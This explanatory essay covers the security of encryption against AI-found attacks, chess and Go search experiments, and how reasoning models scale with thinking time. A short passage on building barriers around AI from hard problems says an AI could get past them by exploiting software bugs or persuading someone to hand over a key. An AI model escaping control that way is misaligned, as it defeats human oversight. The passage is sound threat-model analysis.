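In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Adi Shamir broke it four years later. The code disguised easy knapsack problems as hard ones, and Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise.

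Encryption needs a problem that is hard for an attacker but that the person setting it can already answer. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, uses prime numbers for this. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer. RSA is a form of *public-key* encryption: a website can publish the product for anyone to use to encrypt a message, and only the holder of the primes can read it. RSA uses only products of large random primes because most whole numbers have small factors that are easy to find, with 11 in every 15 divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

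If P equalled NP, a fast method for finding the primes would exist. But P ≠ NP is necessary for secure encryption of this kind, not sufficient, as Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, explains. He refers to five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995:

| World | Problems in NP | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All are easy | Only with keys as long as the messages |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but almost never come up | Only with keys as long as the messages |
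| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but nobody can create hard ones along with their answers | Only with keys as long as the messages |
| Minicrypt | People can create hard instances along with their answers | Also with short keys, for people who already share one |
| Cryptomania | Some of these instances also have a secret shortcut | Also between strangers |

A proof of P ≠ NP would essentially rule out only Algorithmica. Planners would do almost as well in Heuristica as in Algorithmica, because they would rarely encounter a hard instance.

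If public-key encryption is secure, we live in Cryptomania, but that would show only that some carefully chosen families of problems are hard in practice, not that planning is. A fast general method for planning delivery tours would break RSA, but a fast method for factoring probably wouldn't help with delivery tours, because factoring is probably not NP-hard.

### What a millionfold gain buys

The most widely used cipher for people who share a key is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who can only try them one by one has to test half of them on average. At a trillion keys a second, this would take 5.4 × 10¹⁸ years. A computer a million times as powerful would still need 5.4 trillion years, or about 390 times the age of the universe.

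A million is about 2²⁰, so the extra power helps the attacker as much as shortening the key by 20 bits would. A designer can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits, which adds almost no burden for the user. But the key has to be long enough to start with. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

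Better methods have helped attackers far more than faster machines have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, treats a 3,072-bit RSA key as about as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key. RSA keys must be longer because mathematicians have found much faster ways to factor numbers than trying every possible divisor. Elliptic-curve encryption, which does arithmetic with points on a curve, needs a 256-bit key for the same strength.

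Experts have badly misjudged how hard such problems are before. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit product of two primes would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 volunteers factored one with 129 digits in about eight months, using better algorithms and faster computers. A more sudden failure came in 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an isogeny-based encryption scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core.

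In the forum discussion *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Westerbaan (2023) accepted that cryptographers had misjudged how much effort attacks would take because they didn't know of certain algorithms. But he added that some problems may have no solution much faster than the known ones, in which case "even future AI won't make a difference".

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two improved attacks by July, neither of which affected any system in use. One was on a weakened version of AES that repeats its scrambling step fewer times than the real cipher. The other was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for *digital signatures*, which let a computer check who sent a message or wrote a program.

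The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for HAWK. The figures for the two larger versions are counts of elementary logic operations, so they aren't directly comparable with the first row.

| Version | Work to break it before | Work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

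At a billion units of work per second, the attack on the smallest version would have taken 585 years before the improvement and would now take less than five minutes. That is a bigger gain than a millionfold increase in computing power would give, and the model found and verified the improvement in about 60 hours. But the work still grows exponentially, and the two larger versions are still far too hard to break.

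### Anthropic's lattice papers

Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a large enough *quantum computer*, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could break RSA quickly. Such a computer could also quickly break elliptic-curve encryption. Nobody has built one that large, but in 2024 NIST published *post-quantum* standards that should resist it. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions.

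A related problem about equations shows where the difficulty comes from. If x + y = 7 and x − y = 1, it is easy to work out that x is 4 and y is 3. Now suppose there are hundreds of unknowns, and the right-hand side of every equation contains a small random error. The usual method of solving the system combines equations, which also combines their errors until they are too large for the answer to be recovered.

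Lattice problems also link worst-case difficulty to typical-case difficulty. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that a fast method for solving random instances of one lattice problem would also solve the hardest instances of a related one. The hardness of the related problem is still an assumption, because nobody has proved it.

The NIST standards use *structured* lattices to save space. A table of coefficients for 256 equations in 256 unknowns has 65,536 entries, but if each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with one sign changed, 256 numbers describe the whole table. An attacker might be able to exploit this regularity. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already warned in June that one well-known security proof for structured lattices starts from an assumption that no expert would now recommend relying on.

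On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a method for quantum computers that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is far faster than exponential time. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had until then ignored the structure, in effect treating structured lattices as no easier to break than unstructured ones. The new method shows that structured lattices are easier to break when the blocks in the table are extremely large.

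The blocks in ML-KEM and ML-DSA have only 256 rows. The standards increase security by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, while the speed-up applies as the blocks grow. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key, so the older attacks are much faster, though still far beyond practical reach.

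The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Anthropic had shared drafts with several of them two weeks before publication. The group expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time.

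Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and its other three papers strengthen the theory behind those lattices. In *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that the company now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The company still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key schemes available.

CIRG recommends that organizations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations. It also advises them to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics and to design systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly.

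These results favour the view that hard problems often have exploitable structure, since the models found some in a family of problems that experts had chosen and studied for years. But the structure they found did not make the problems practical to solve at the sizes people use.

### Undisclosed weaknesses

On 28 November Basu and Sabin reported that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. This was still true on 6 December, but by then two AI companies had confirmed that they knew of weaknesses they hadn't published.

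On 2 December the White House cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies added that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

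OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected systems or revealed whether the discoveries break or only weaken them, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

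Everything more specific is rumour or inference. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the main versions:

- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular encryption library, inferred from the NSA's advice that an ordinary computer may be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves.
- The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that somebody had broken one such curve, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do.
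- Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings.

The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and eight technology companies backed the advice. In June, President Trump had ordered US agencies to finish the move by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

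Organizations have good reasons to switch encryption quickly even without an immediate threat. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If an organization takes five years to switch and its records must stay secret for 20, its current encryption has to last 25 years. But Soghoian warns that a rushed change would cost more and could take down important systems.

Codebreakers have reasons to hide their successes, so the lack of a public break is only moderate evidence that current encryption can withstand the best AI models. IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to analyse ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request until others rediscovered it more than a decade later. Reports of failed attacks would also be informative, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each.

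### Around the mathematics

No one has proved that RSA, elliptic-curve encryption or the lattice standards are secure. People trust these systems because many experts have tried and failed to break them.

A problem, however hard, protects a system only if attackers have to solve it. In 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a bug in a popular encryption program that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including keys and passwords. Attackers could do this without breaking the underlying mathematics, which was sound. Soghoian notes that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed a lot about the NSA's hacking and its efforts to plant secret weaknesses in equipment and standards, but very little about codebreaking. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that IBM attributes most data breaches to human error.

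The same has been true of AI so far. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find flaws in eight published cryptographic designs. Each flaw was in how the design used a hard problem, and the problem itself remained unsolved. Mythos Preview improved attacks only on a weakened version of AES and a signature scheme not yet in use, but it could exploit flaws in almost every piece of software Anthropic tested it on.

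This weakens Adams's suggestion that people could build barriers around AI from hard problems. Such a barrier could hold against a far more intelligent system if breaking the code were the only way through. But an AI could also look for a bug in the software or persuade someone to hand over the key.

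## Experiments on search and computing power in board games

The records of solvers and codebreakers rarely show what computing power alone contributes, because their methods and computers change at the same time. Board games allow a cleaner test, in which a researcher gives one copy of a program twice as long to think as another and counts how often it wins.

### How programs look ahead

A *ply* is one move by one player. In the basic method, called *minimax*, a program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on for a fixed number of plies, and gives each final position a score for how good it looks. It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose White can play A or B. Black's two replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to White, so A is worth 3. The replies to B lead to positions worth 1 and 9, so B is worth 1 and White should play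 A.

A typical middlegame position in chess has about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of final positions by about 35. Eight plies lead to 2.3 trillion positions. *Alpha-beta pruning* skips the positions that can't affect the choice of move. In the example, once the program has found the reply that limits B to 1, it can skip the other reply, because A is already better. A program that always tried the best moves first would need to score only 3 million of the 2.3 trillion positions. Each extra ply would then multiply the work by about 6, the square root of 35.

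Modern engines also abandon lines that merely look unpromising. According to the documentation of Stockfish, the leading free chess engine, version 15.1 follows an average of about 1.5 moves per ply in very deep searches. The work still grows exponentially with depth, but doubling the work adds about 1.7 plies, compared with a fifth of a ply for plain minimax. Because of this pruning, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced mate that plain minimax would find.

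### What a rating lead means

Most of these experiments measure playing strength on the Elo scale. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

Gwern uses this formula to argue against the premise that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best engine of 2016, Komodo, was rated 3358, which is 476 points higher. Since 10^(476/400) is about 15.5, Komodo's expected score against Carlsen is 15.5/16.5, or 0.94. If Komodo won each game with that probability and lost the rest, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

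That calculation ignores draws, and including them would probably make the result even more certain. Komodo would also score 0.94 if it won 88 per cent of the games and drew the other 12 per cent. It would then fail to win a five-game match only if it drew all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. The 476-point gap is only illustrative, though, because people and engines mostly earn their ratings against separate groups of opponents.

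### Chess programs against deeper copies

Ken Thompson ran the pioneering experiment with Belle, the world computer chess champion at the time. He played 20-game matches between versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply, using depths from 3 to 8 plies. Each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points, with no sign of diminishing returns. If each extra ply took about 5.5 times as much computation, the gain was roughly 100 points per doubling of computation.

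Thompson also estimated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Deep Blue searched about 12 plies in a typical position when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results that followed:

| Year | Program | Games per match | Average Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 20 | 246 per ply |
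| 1983 | Belle | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | At least 32 | 156 per doubling of time |
| 1990 | Hitech | 16 | 195 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 50 | 109 per doubling of speed, using more processors |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 80 | About 200 per ply |

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that extra search brought steady gains in chess, where a program searching one ply deeper took roughly 80 per cent of the points, while in Othello and checkers the gains shrank with depth. They argued that chess had diminishing returns too, but that these were hidden because chess programs made many mistakes and played unusually long games against themselves, which gave the deeper searcher many chances to profit from a mistake.

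Heinz wasn't convinced by this argument and objected that all the earlier matches were too short to settle the matter. If a program scores 75 per cent in 20 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of anywhere from 42 to 478 rating points. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

He therefore had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The seventh ply added 169 rating points, the ninth 118 and the twelfth 84. The gains from the sixth and seventh plies were larger than any from the ninth onwards, with 95 per cent confidence. The deeper version lost about 11 per cent of its games at every depth, but as the search deepened, its wins fell from 56 to 36 per cent and draws rose from 31 to 52 per cent.

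Another way to study returns is to record how often a program changes its chosen move as it searches deeper. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions and found that, at depths from 9 to 14 plies, each extra ply still changed the move about 16 per cent of the time. However, the new move isn't necessarily much better than the old one. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns depended on how favourable the position was and how accurately the program evaluated positions.

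### Doubling the time of modern engines

Later engines prune so heavily that their plies are not comparable to Belle's. A contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* estimated that an extra ply adds about 50 Elo points, and said that it often takes less than twice the time. Gains per doubling of time are easier to compare across generations of engines.

In a test on rebel13.nl, a site about chess engines, Stockfish 9 from 2018 scored 65 per cent against itself in fast games when it had twice as much time, a lead of 109 Elo points. The same site's *time odds matches* show the gain shrinking with each doubling of time for a later engine, Komodo Dragon 2.5. Going from one second to two added 55 points, and the next three doublings added 47, 44 and 34.

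All these engines are now outdated. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18, which was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17. Some rating lists had already put Stockfish 15.1 above 4,000. According to the Stockfish documentation, nobody can measure the engine's lead over people any more, because that would require a person to win or draw at least a handful of games.

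### Training and thinking in Hex, Go and chess

Stockfish's predecessors relied mainly on search. *AlphaZero*, a method from Google DeepMind, relies more on learning. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and its suggestions guide a tree search toward certain lines. The network then trains on the results of the search and the games, which improves its suggestions. Computation can therefore improve play either through training beforehand or through *thinking compute*, the search during a game.

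In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the effects of search and computing power in Hex. Players take turns placing stones, the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins, and draws are impossible. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he could measure how far each version was from perfect play.

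Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board. A player with twice the opponent's compute therefore wins about 70 per cent of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds, and a player with ten times the compute wins about 95 per cent. But each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a thousand times as much compute extends perfect play by only three or four board sizes. Extra compute can therefore seem to achieve little when measured by the largest board a player can master, even though it gives a player a large advantage over an opponent on the same board.

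This is close to what blind search would produce. In the earlier contest between firms that draw plans at random, the odds of winning are proportional to the number of tries, so each tenfold increase in tries adds exactly 400 Elo points. Jones notes the resemblance and speculates that Hex players may in effect be drawing from pools of strategies, but accepts that it could be a coincidence. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses 400 points as a threshold for AI agents. An agent that gains less than that from ten times the compute would do better to restart several times and keep its best attempt.

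Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play. He had expected search to take far less computation than training for the same improvement, since search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. But for each network, extra search eventually stopped helping, and extra training can't reduce the search below a single position.

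AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's forerunner in Go, shows how much search can add to a trained network. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind measured its rating at 5,185 with five seconds of thinking per move. The same network was rated 3,055 when it simply played the move it ranked highest, without any search. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, while the full system was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

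In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) repeated this comparison at several levels of search. The chess network trained for 2.5 days on eight gaming graphics cards, which cost $43 to rent, and then played Stockfish 13 at fixed limits.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
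| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The decline is probably a little exaggerated, because the two largest searches explored several lines at once to save time, which can make each choice worse, and because draws became more common.

Braun also trained a network with a thirteenth of the full network's parameters. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2,873 points, slightly less than the full network reached with 1,000 searches, so a hundred times as much search did not make up for its weaker judgement. Better judgement therefore helps a planner a great deal, even where extra thinking has nearly stopped helping.

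### From logarithmic returns to near-certain victory

Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a constant Elo gain per doubling of compute can describe a large advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) converts ratings into *Bradley–Terry strength*, which works like a number of lottery tickets. A player's chance of winning a game is their share of the two players' tickets, and a lead of 400 points means holding ten times as many tickets as the opponent. If Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, strength grows as a power of compute. In Jones's Hex experiment, each tenfold increase in compute added 500 points, so the power is 500/400, or 1.25, and strength grows faster than compute.

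Other games and tasks show the same pattern. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found it in Connect Four and Pentago, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends it to single-player tasks by treating a comparison of two agents' scores as a match. Elo is again linear in the logarithm of training compute.

The extra computation needed for near-certain victory depends heavily on how many points each doubling of computation adds. The table shows how much a 476-point lead would require if that gain stayed constant.

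| Elo gain per doubling | Where it occurred | Computation needed for a 476-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Training for Hex | 9 times the opponent's |
| 100 | Belle, about 1980 | 27 times |
| 55 | Komodo Dragon, one second to two | 400 times |
| 34 | Komodo Dragon, eight seconds to sixteen | 16,000 times |

Komodo Dragon's gains were still falling, so even with 16,000 times the computation it would probably not beat itself by that margin. This hardly matters in games against people. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a faster machine would gain almost nothing.

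### Draws, blind spots and perfect play

Draws account for part of the decline in the Elo gain per doubling of computing time in chess. The Stockfish documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner's lead is 60 Elo points, but without the draws it would be 391. In the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a tester of the program Gaviota reported that the gain per doubling fell much less when he left out the draws.

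The best chess engines now draw nearly all their games against equals from balanced openings, so testers often start from positions that favour one side. *Doubling of time control*, a forum analysis of games by Komodo 9.3, projected that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800 the engine would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from twice the time.

If draws are common under perfect play, they limit what any planner can achieve. Suppose a player draws half its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect opponent scores 75 per cent, a lead of 191 Elo points, and more computation cannot increase it. Contests where a competent defender can force a stalemate may have a similar limit.

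A rating also doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play. Jones could measure that distance in Hex only because MoHex plays perfectly, and nothing plays full chess perfectly. Matches between copies of one program probably make extra search look more valuable than it would be against a different opponent. The copies evaluate positions the same way, so the one that searches deeper tends to find whatever the other finds and more.

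Elo also assumes that strength is *transitive*, so a player who beats a strong opponent should beat a weaker one. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors and can fail in Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go engine far stronger than any person. Their program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by causing it to make a mistake about surrounded groups of stones, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. People then learned the trick and used it against KataGo themselves. A planner that is much stronger on average may therefore still lose to a weaker opponent that exploits a specific flaw.

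### When deeper search does harm

In some artificial games, looking further ahead makes a program play worse. Dana Nau discovered this *search pathology* around 1980, and Don Beal found it independently.

Suppose every position offers two moves and every game ends in a win or a loss. The player to move has a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. The results at the end of the game are random and independent, with odds chosen so that the player to move has a win in about 62 per cent of positions at every level. A program has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any position it looks at, however deep in the game.

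In a lost position, both moves lead to wins for the opponent, so the program has to evaluate both correctly. It fails 19 per cent of the time. It fails less often in a won position, because it may have two winning moves or its errors on the two moves may cancel out. Averaged over all positions, its error rate rises from 10 per cent without search to 11.7 per cent with one ply and 14.1 per cent with two, because each ply gives the program more estimates to combine and a single wrong one can make the result wrong.

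This problem is mostly absent in chess because the values of nearby positions are related. A side that is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead a few moves later, so errors don't accumulate in the same way. Nau found that the pathology disappeared in artificial games where neighbouring positions had similar values. Judea Pearl added that real games contain blunders that end them early, and a search that reaches the end of a game doesn't have to estimate the result.

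### From board games to other plans

These experiments undermine the inference that extra thinking must have small effects because planning problems are hard. Chess and Go are exponentially hard on large boards, and the returns to search diminish in both, yet programs beat the best people almost every time. Each side in a chess game also makes dozens of decisions, and slightly better choices can add up to a win. The same may be true of a long negotiation or campaign.

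A chess program can calculate exactly what each move will do, but planners outside such games often have to rely on imperfect models. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will get every step of a 16-step line right only 44 per cent of the time, and every step of a 50-step line only 8 per cent of the time. Past some depth, the planner is mostly examining futures that won't happen. More computing power can then help only if it also improves the model, which may take data that more thinking can't supply.

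Games also have a clear goal and are easy to practice. Braun's network learned from 3.25 million games, usually from their actual results, whereas nobody can fight a war a million times to compare plans. Even in chess, feedback can be unreliable. Braun's system stops very long games and estimates who would have won. An earlier version based these estimates on a shallow search, and at the worst point more than a third of its training positions were labeled with them. The program had too little reliable practice at finishing won games, so more games reached the length limit and produced more poor estimates.

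The results therefore apply best to tasks that a computer can simulate accurately and score automatically, such as designing a chip or finding a flaw in software, and less well to politics or war.

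## Experiments on thinking time in reasoning models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. Researchers can therefore do with language models what Thompson and Heinz did with chess programs, which is to give a model more time and measure how much better it does. There are three main ways to spend the extra computation:

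- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Companies train *reasoning models* for this by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer, and the models learn to check their work and try another approach when one fails.
- **Many samples and a chooser.** The model answers the same question many times, and something picks one of the answers. The chooser can be a majority vote, a second model that scores answers, or an outside test such as running a program to see if it works.
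- **Guided search and teams.** A scoring model judges unfinished solutions so that the computer continues only the promising ones, much as a chess engine prunes. Alternatively, many copies of a model work as agents that divide up a problem and exchange messages.

Independent samples are a blind search, like the best of N plans. Longer reasoning and guided search can use what earlier steps revealed.

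### The findings of 2024

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with a graph of its accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for US school students. Accuracy rose along a nearly straight line as thinking compute increased, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. The axis had no numbers, so outsiders could not calculate the gain from each doubling of compute. OpenAI did publish figures for sampling, in which o1 scored 74 per cent with one answer per problem, 83 per cent using the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring model picked from 1,000 answers.

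A version of o1 scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with the usual 50 submissions per problem. That is about what an average contestant gets. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 with 50 submissions. The better model made up for a 200-fold difference in attempts, as Braun's larger chess network made up for a hundredfold difference in search.

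Charlie Snell and colleagues asked in August 2024 how best to use a fixed amount of compute for thinking. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easier mathematics problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched plain best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra thinking could beat a model 14 times as large. On the hardest problems, extra thinking hardly helped, and using the compute for a larger model worked better.

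### What a doubling adds, with and without a checker

A month earlier, Bradley Brown and colleagues had shown how much results depend on the way the final answer is chosen. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer was right. Coverage is the score a model would get if a perfect checker picked from its answers. The table compares some of their results with figures that AI companies and the organizers of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles published in 2024 and early 2025.

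| Model and test | Chooser | Extra compute | Score | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixing software bugs | Perfect | 250 times | 16% to 56% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, contest mathematics | Perfect | 100 times | 83% to 98% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, contest mathematics | Best of several votes and scoring models | 100 times | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.1 |
| o1, AIME | Scoring model | 1,000 times | 74% to 93% | 1.9 |
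| o1, AIME | Vote | 64 times | 74% to 83% | 1.5 |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI | Not disclosed | 172 times | 76% to 88% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graduate science questions | Scoring model | 256 times | 78% to 85% | 0.8 |

The two rows for Llama 3 are based on the same answers. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 made it much more likely that at least one answer was right, but voting and scoring models failed to identify it.

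Voting stops helping because it converges on whatever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. More votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Given ten samples, a perfect checker would find the right answer 97 per cent of the time.

Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in 2024 that an imperfect checker also limits the accuracy of repeated sampling. If a model is right once in 1,000 tries and the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad answers, only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are right, however many samples the model draws. To raise that figure to 99.9 per cent, the checker would have to accept only one bad answer in a million.

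In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues built a small reasoning model and made it continue reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. This raised its score on AIME from 50 to 57 per cent, but the score stopped improving by about the sixth "Wait". Extending the model's reasoning too many times could make it repeat itself.

Percentage points also make late gains look small. When Llama's coverage rose from 83 to 98 per cent, its failures fell by a factor of 11. The failure rate matters more than the score to someone who needs every step of a long plan to work.

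### How fixed chances produce a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage followed a smooth curve, close to a power law, as the number of tries grew over several orders of magnitude. This seems odd at first, because if a model has a fixed chance p of solving a problem on each try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. When p is 10 per cent, the chance of failure is about 10 per cent after 22 tries and about 1 per cent after 44.

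Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the puzzle in 2025. A benchmark mixes problems with very different values of p, the chance of solving a problem on a single try. The easy ones are solved within a few tries, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k tries is 1/(k + 1), which is 10 per cent after 9 tries, 1 per cent after 99 and 0.1 per cent after 999. More generally, if the share of problems with p below x shrinks as xᵇ for small x, the failure rate shrinks as k^(−b). With b = 1/2, a hundred times as many tries reduce failures by a factor of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues could therefore forecast the whole curve from success rates on single tries, using far less compute than the full experiment.

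A different mixture of problems produces logarithmic returns. If the chances of success on a single try are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from near-certainty down to one in a million, each doubling of tries solves about another 5% of the problems until the score nears 100%.

A logarithmic curve may reflect the mixture of problems in a benchmark more than the effect of extra thinking on any one of them. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it will succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time with a thousand tries, 63 per cent with a million, and more than 99 per cent with five million. If the chance is zero because the model lacks a necessary idea, no number of tries will help.

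### Puzzles of growing size

The best-known negative result came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

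On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in a note that he wrote with an AI model and later described as partly a joke. The note contained errors, but two of its objections were serious. First, solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote one. Second, some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that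 holds three, yet Apple marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated both tests. On solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at about eight disks, even when they produced the moves a few at a time, so lack of output space doesn't fully explain the failures.

A small, constant error rate explains much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time solves the Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks 88 per cent of the time, with 10 disks 36 per cent and with 12 disks 2 per cent. This looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally good at every move. A constant error rate doesn't explain why one of the models Apple tested made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower but went wrong after about four in a river crossing puzzle that takes 11.

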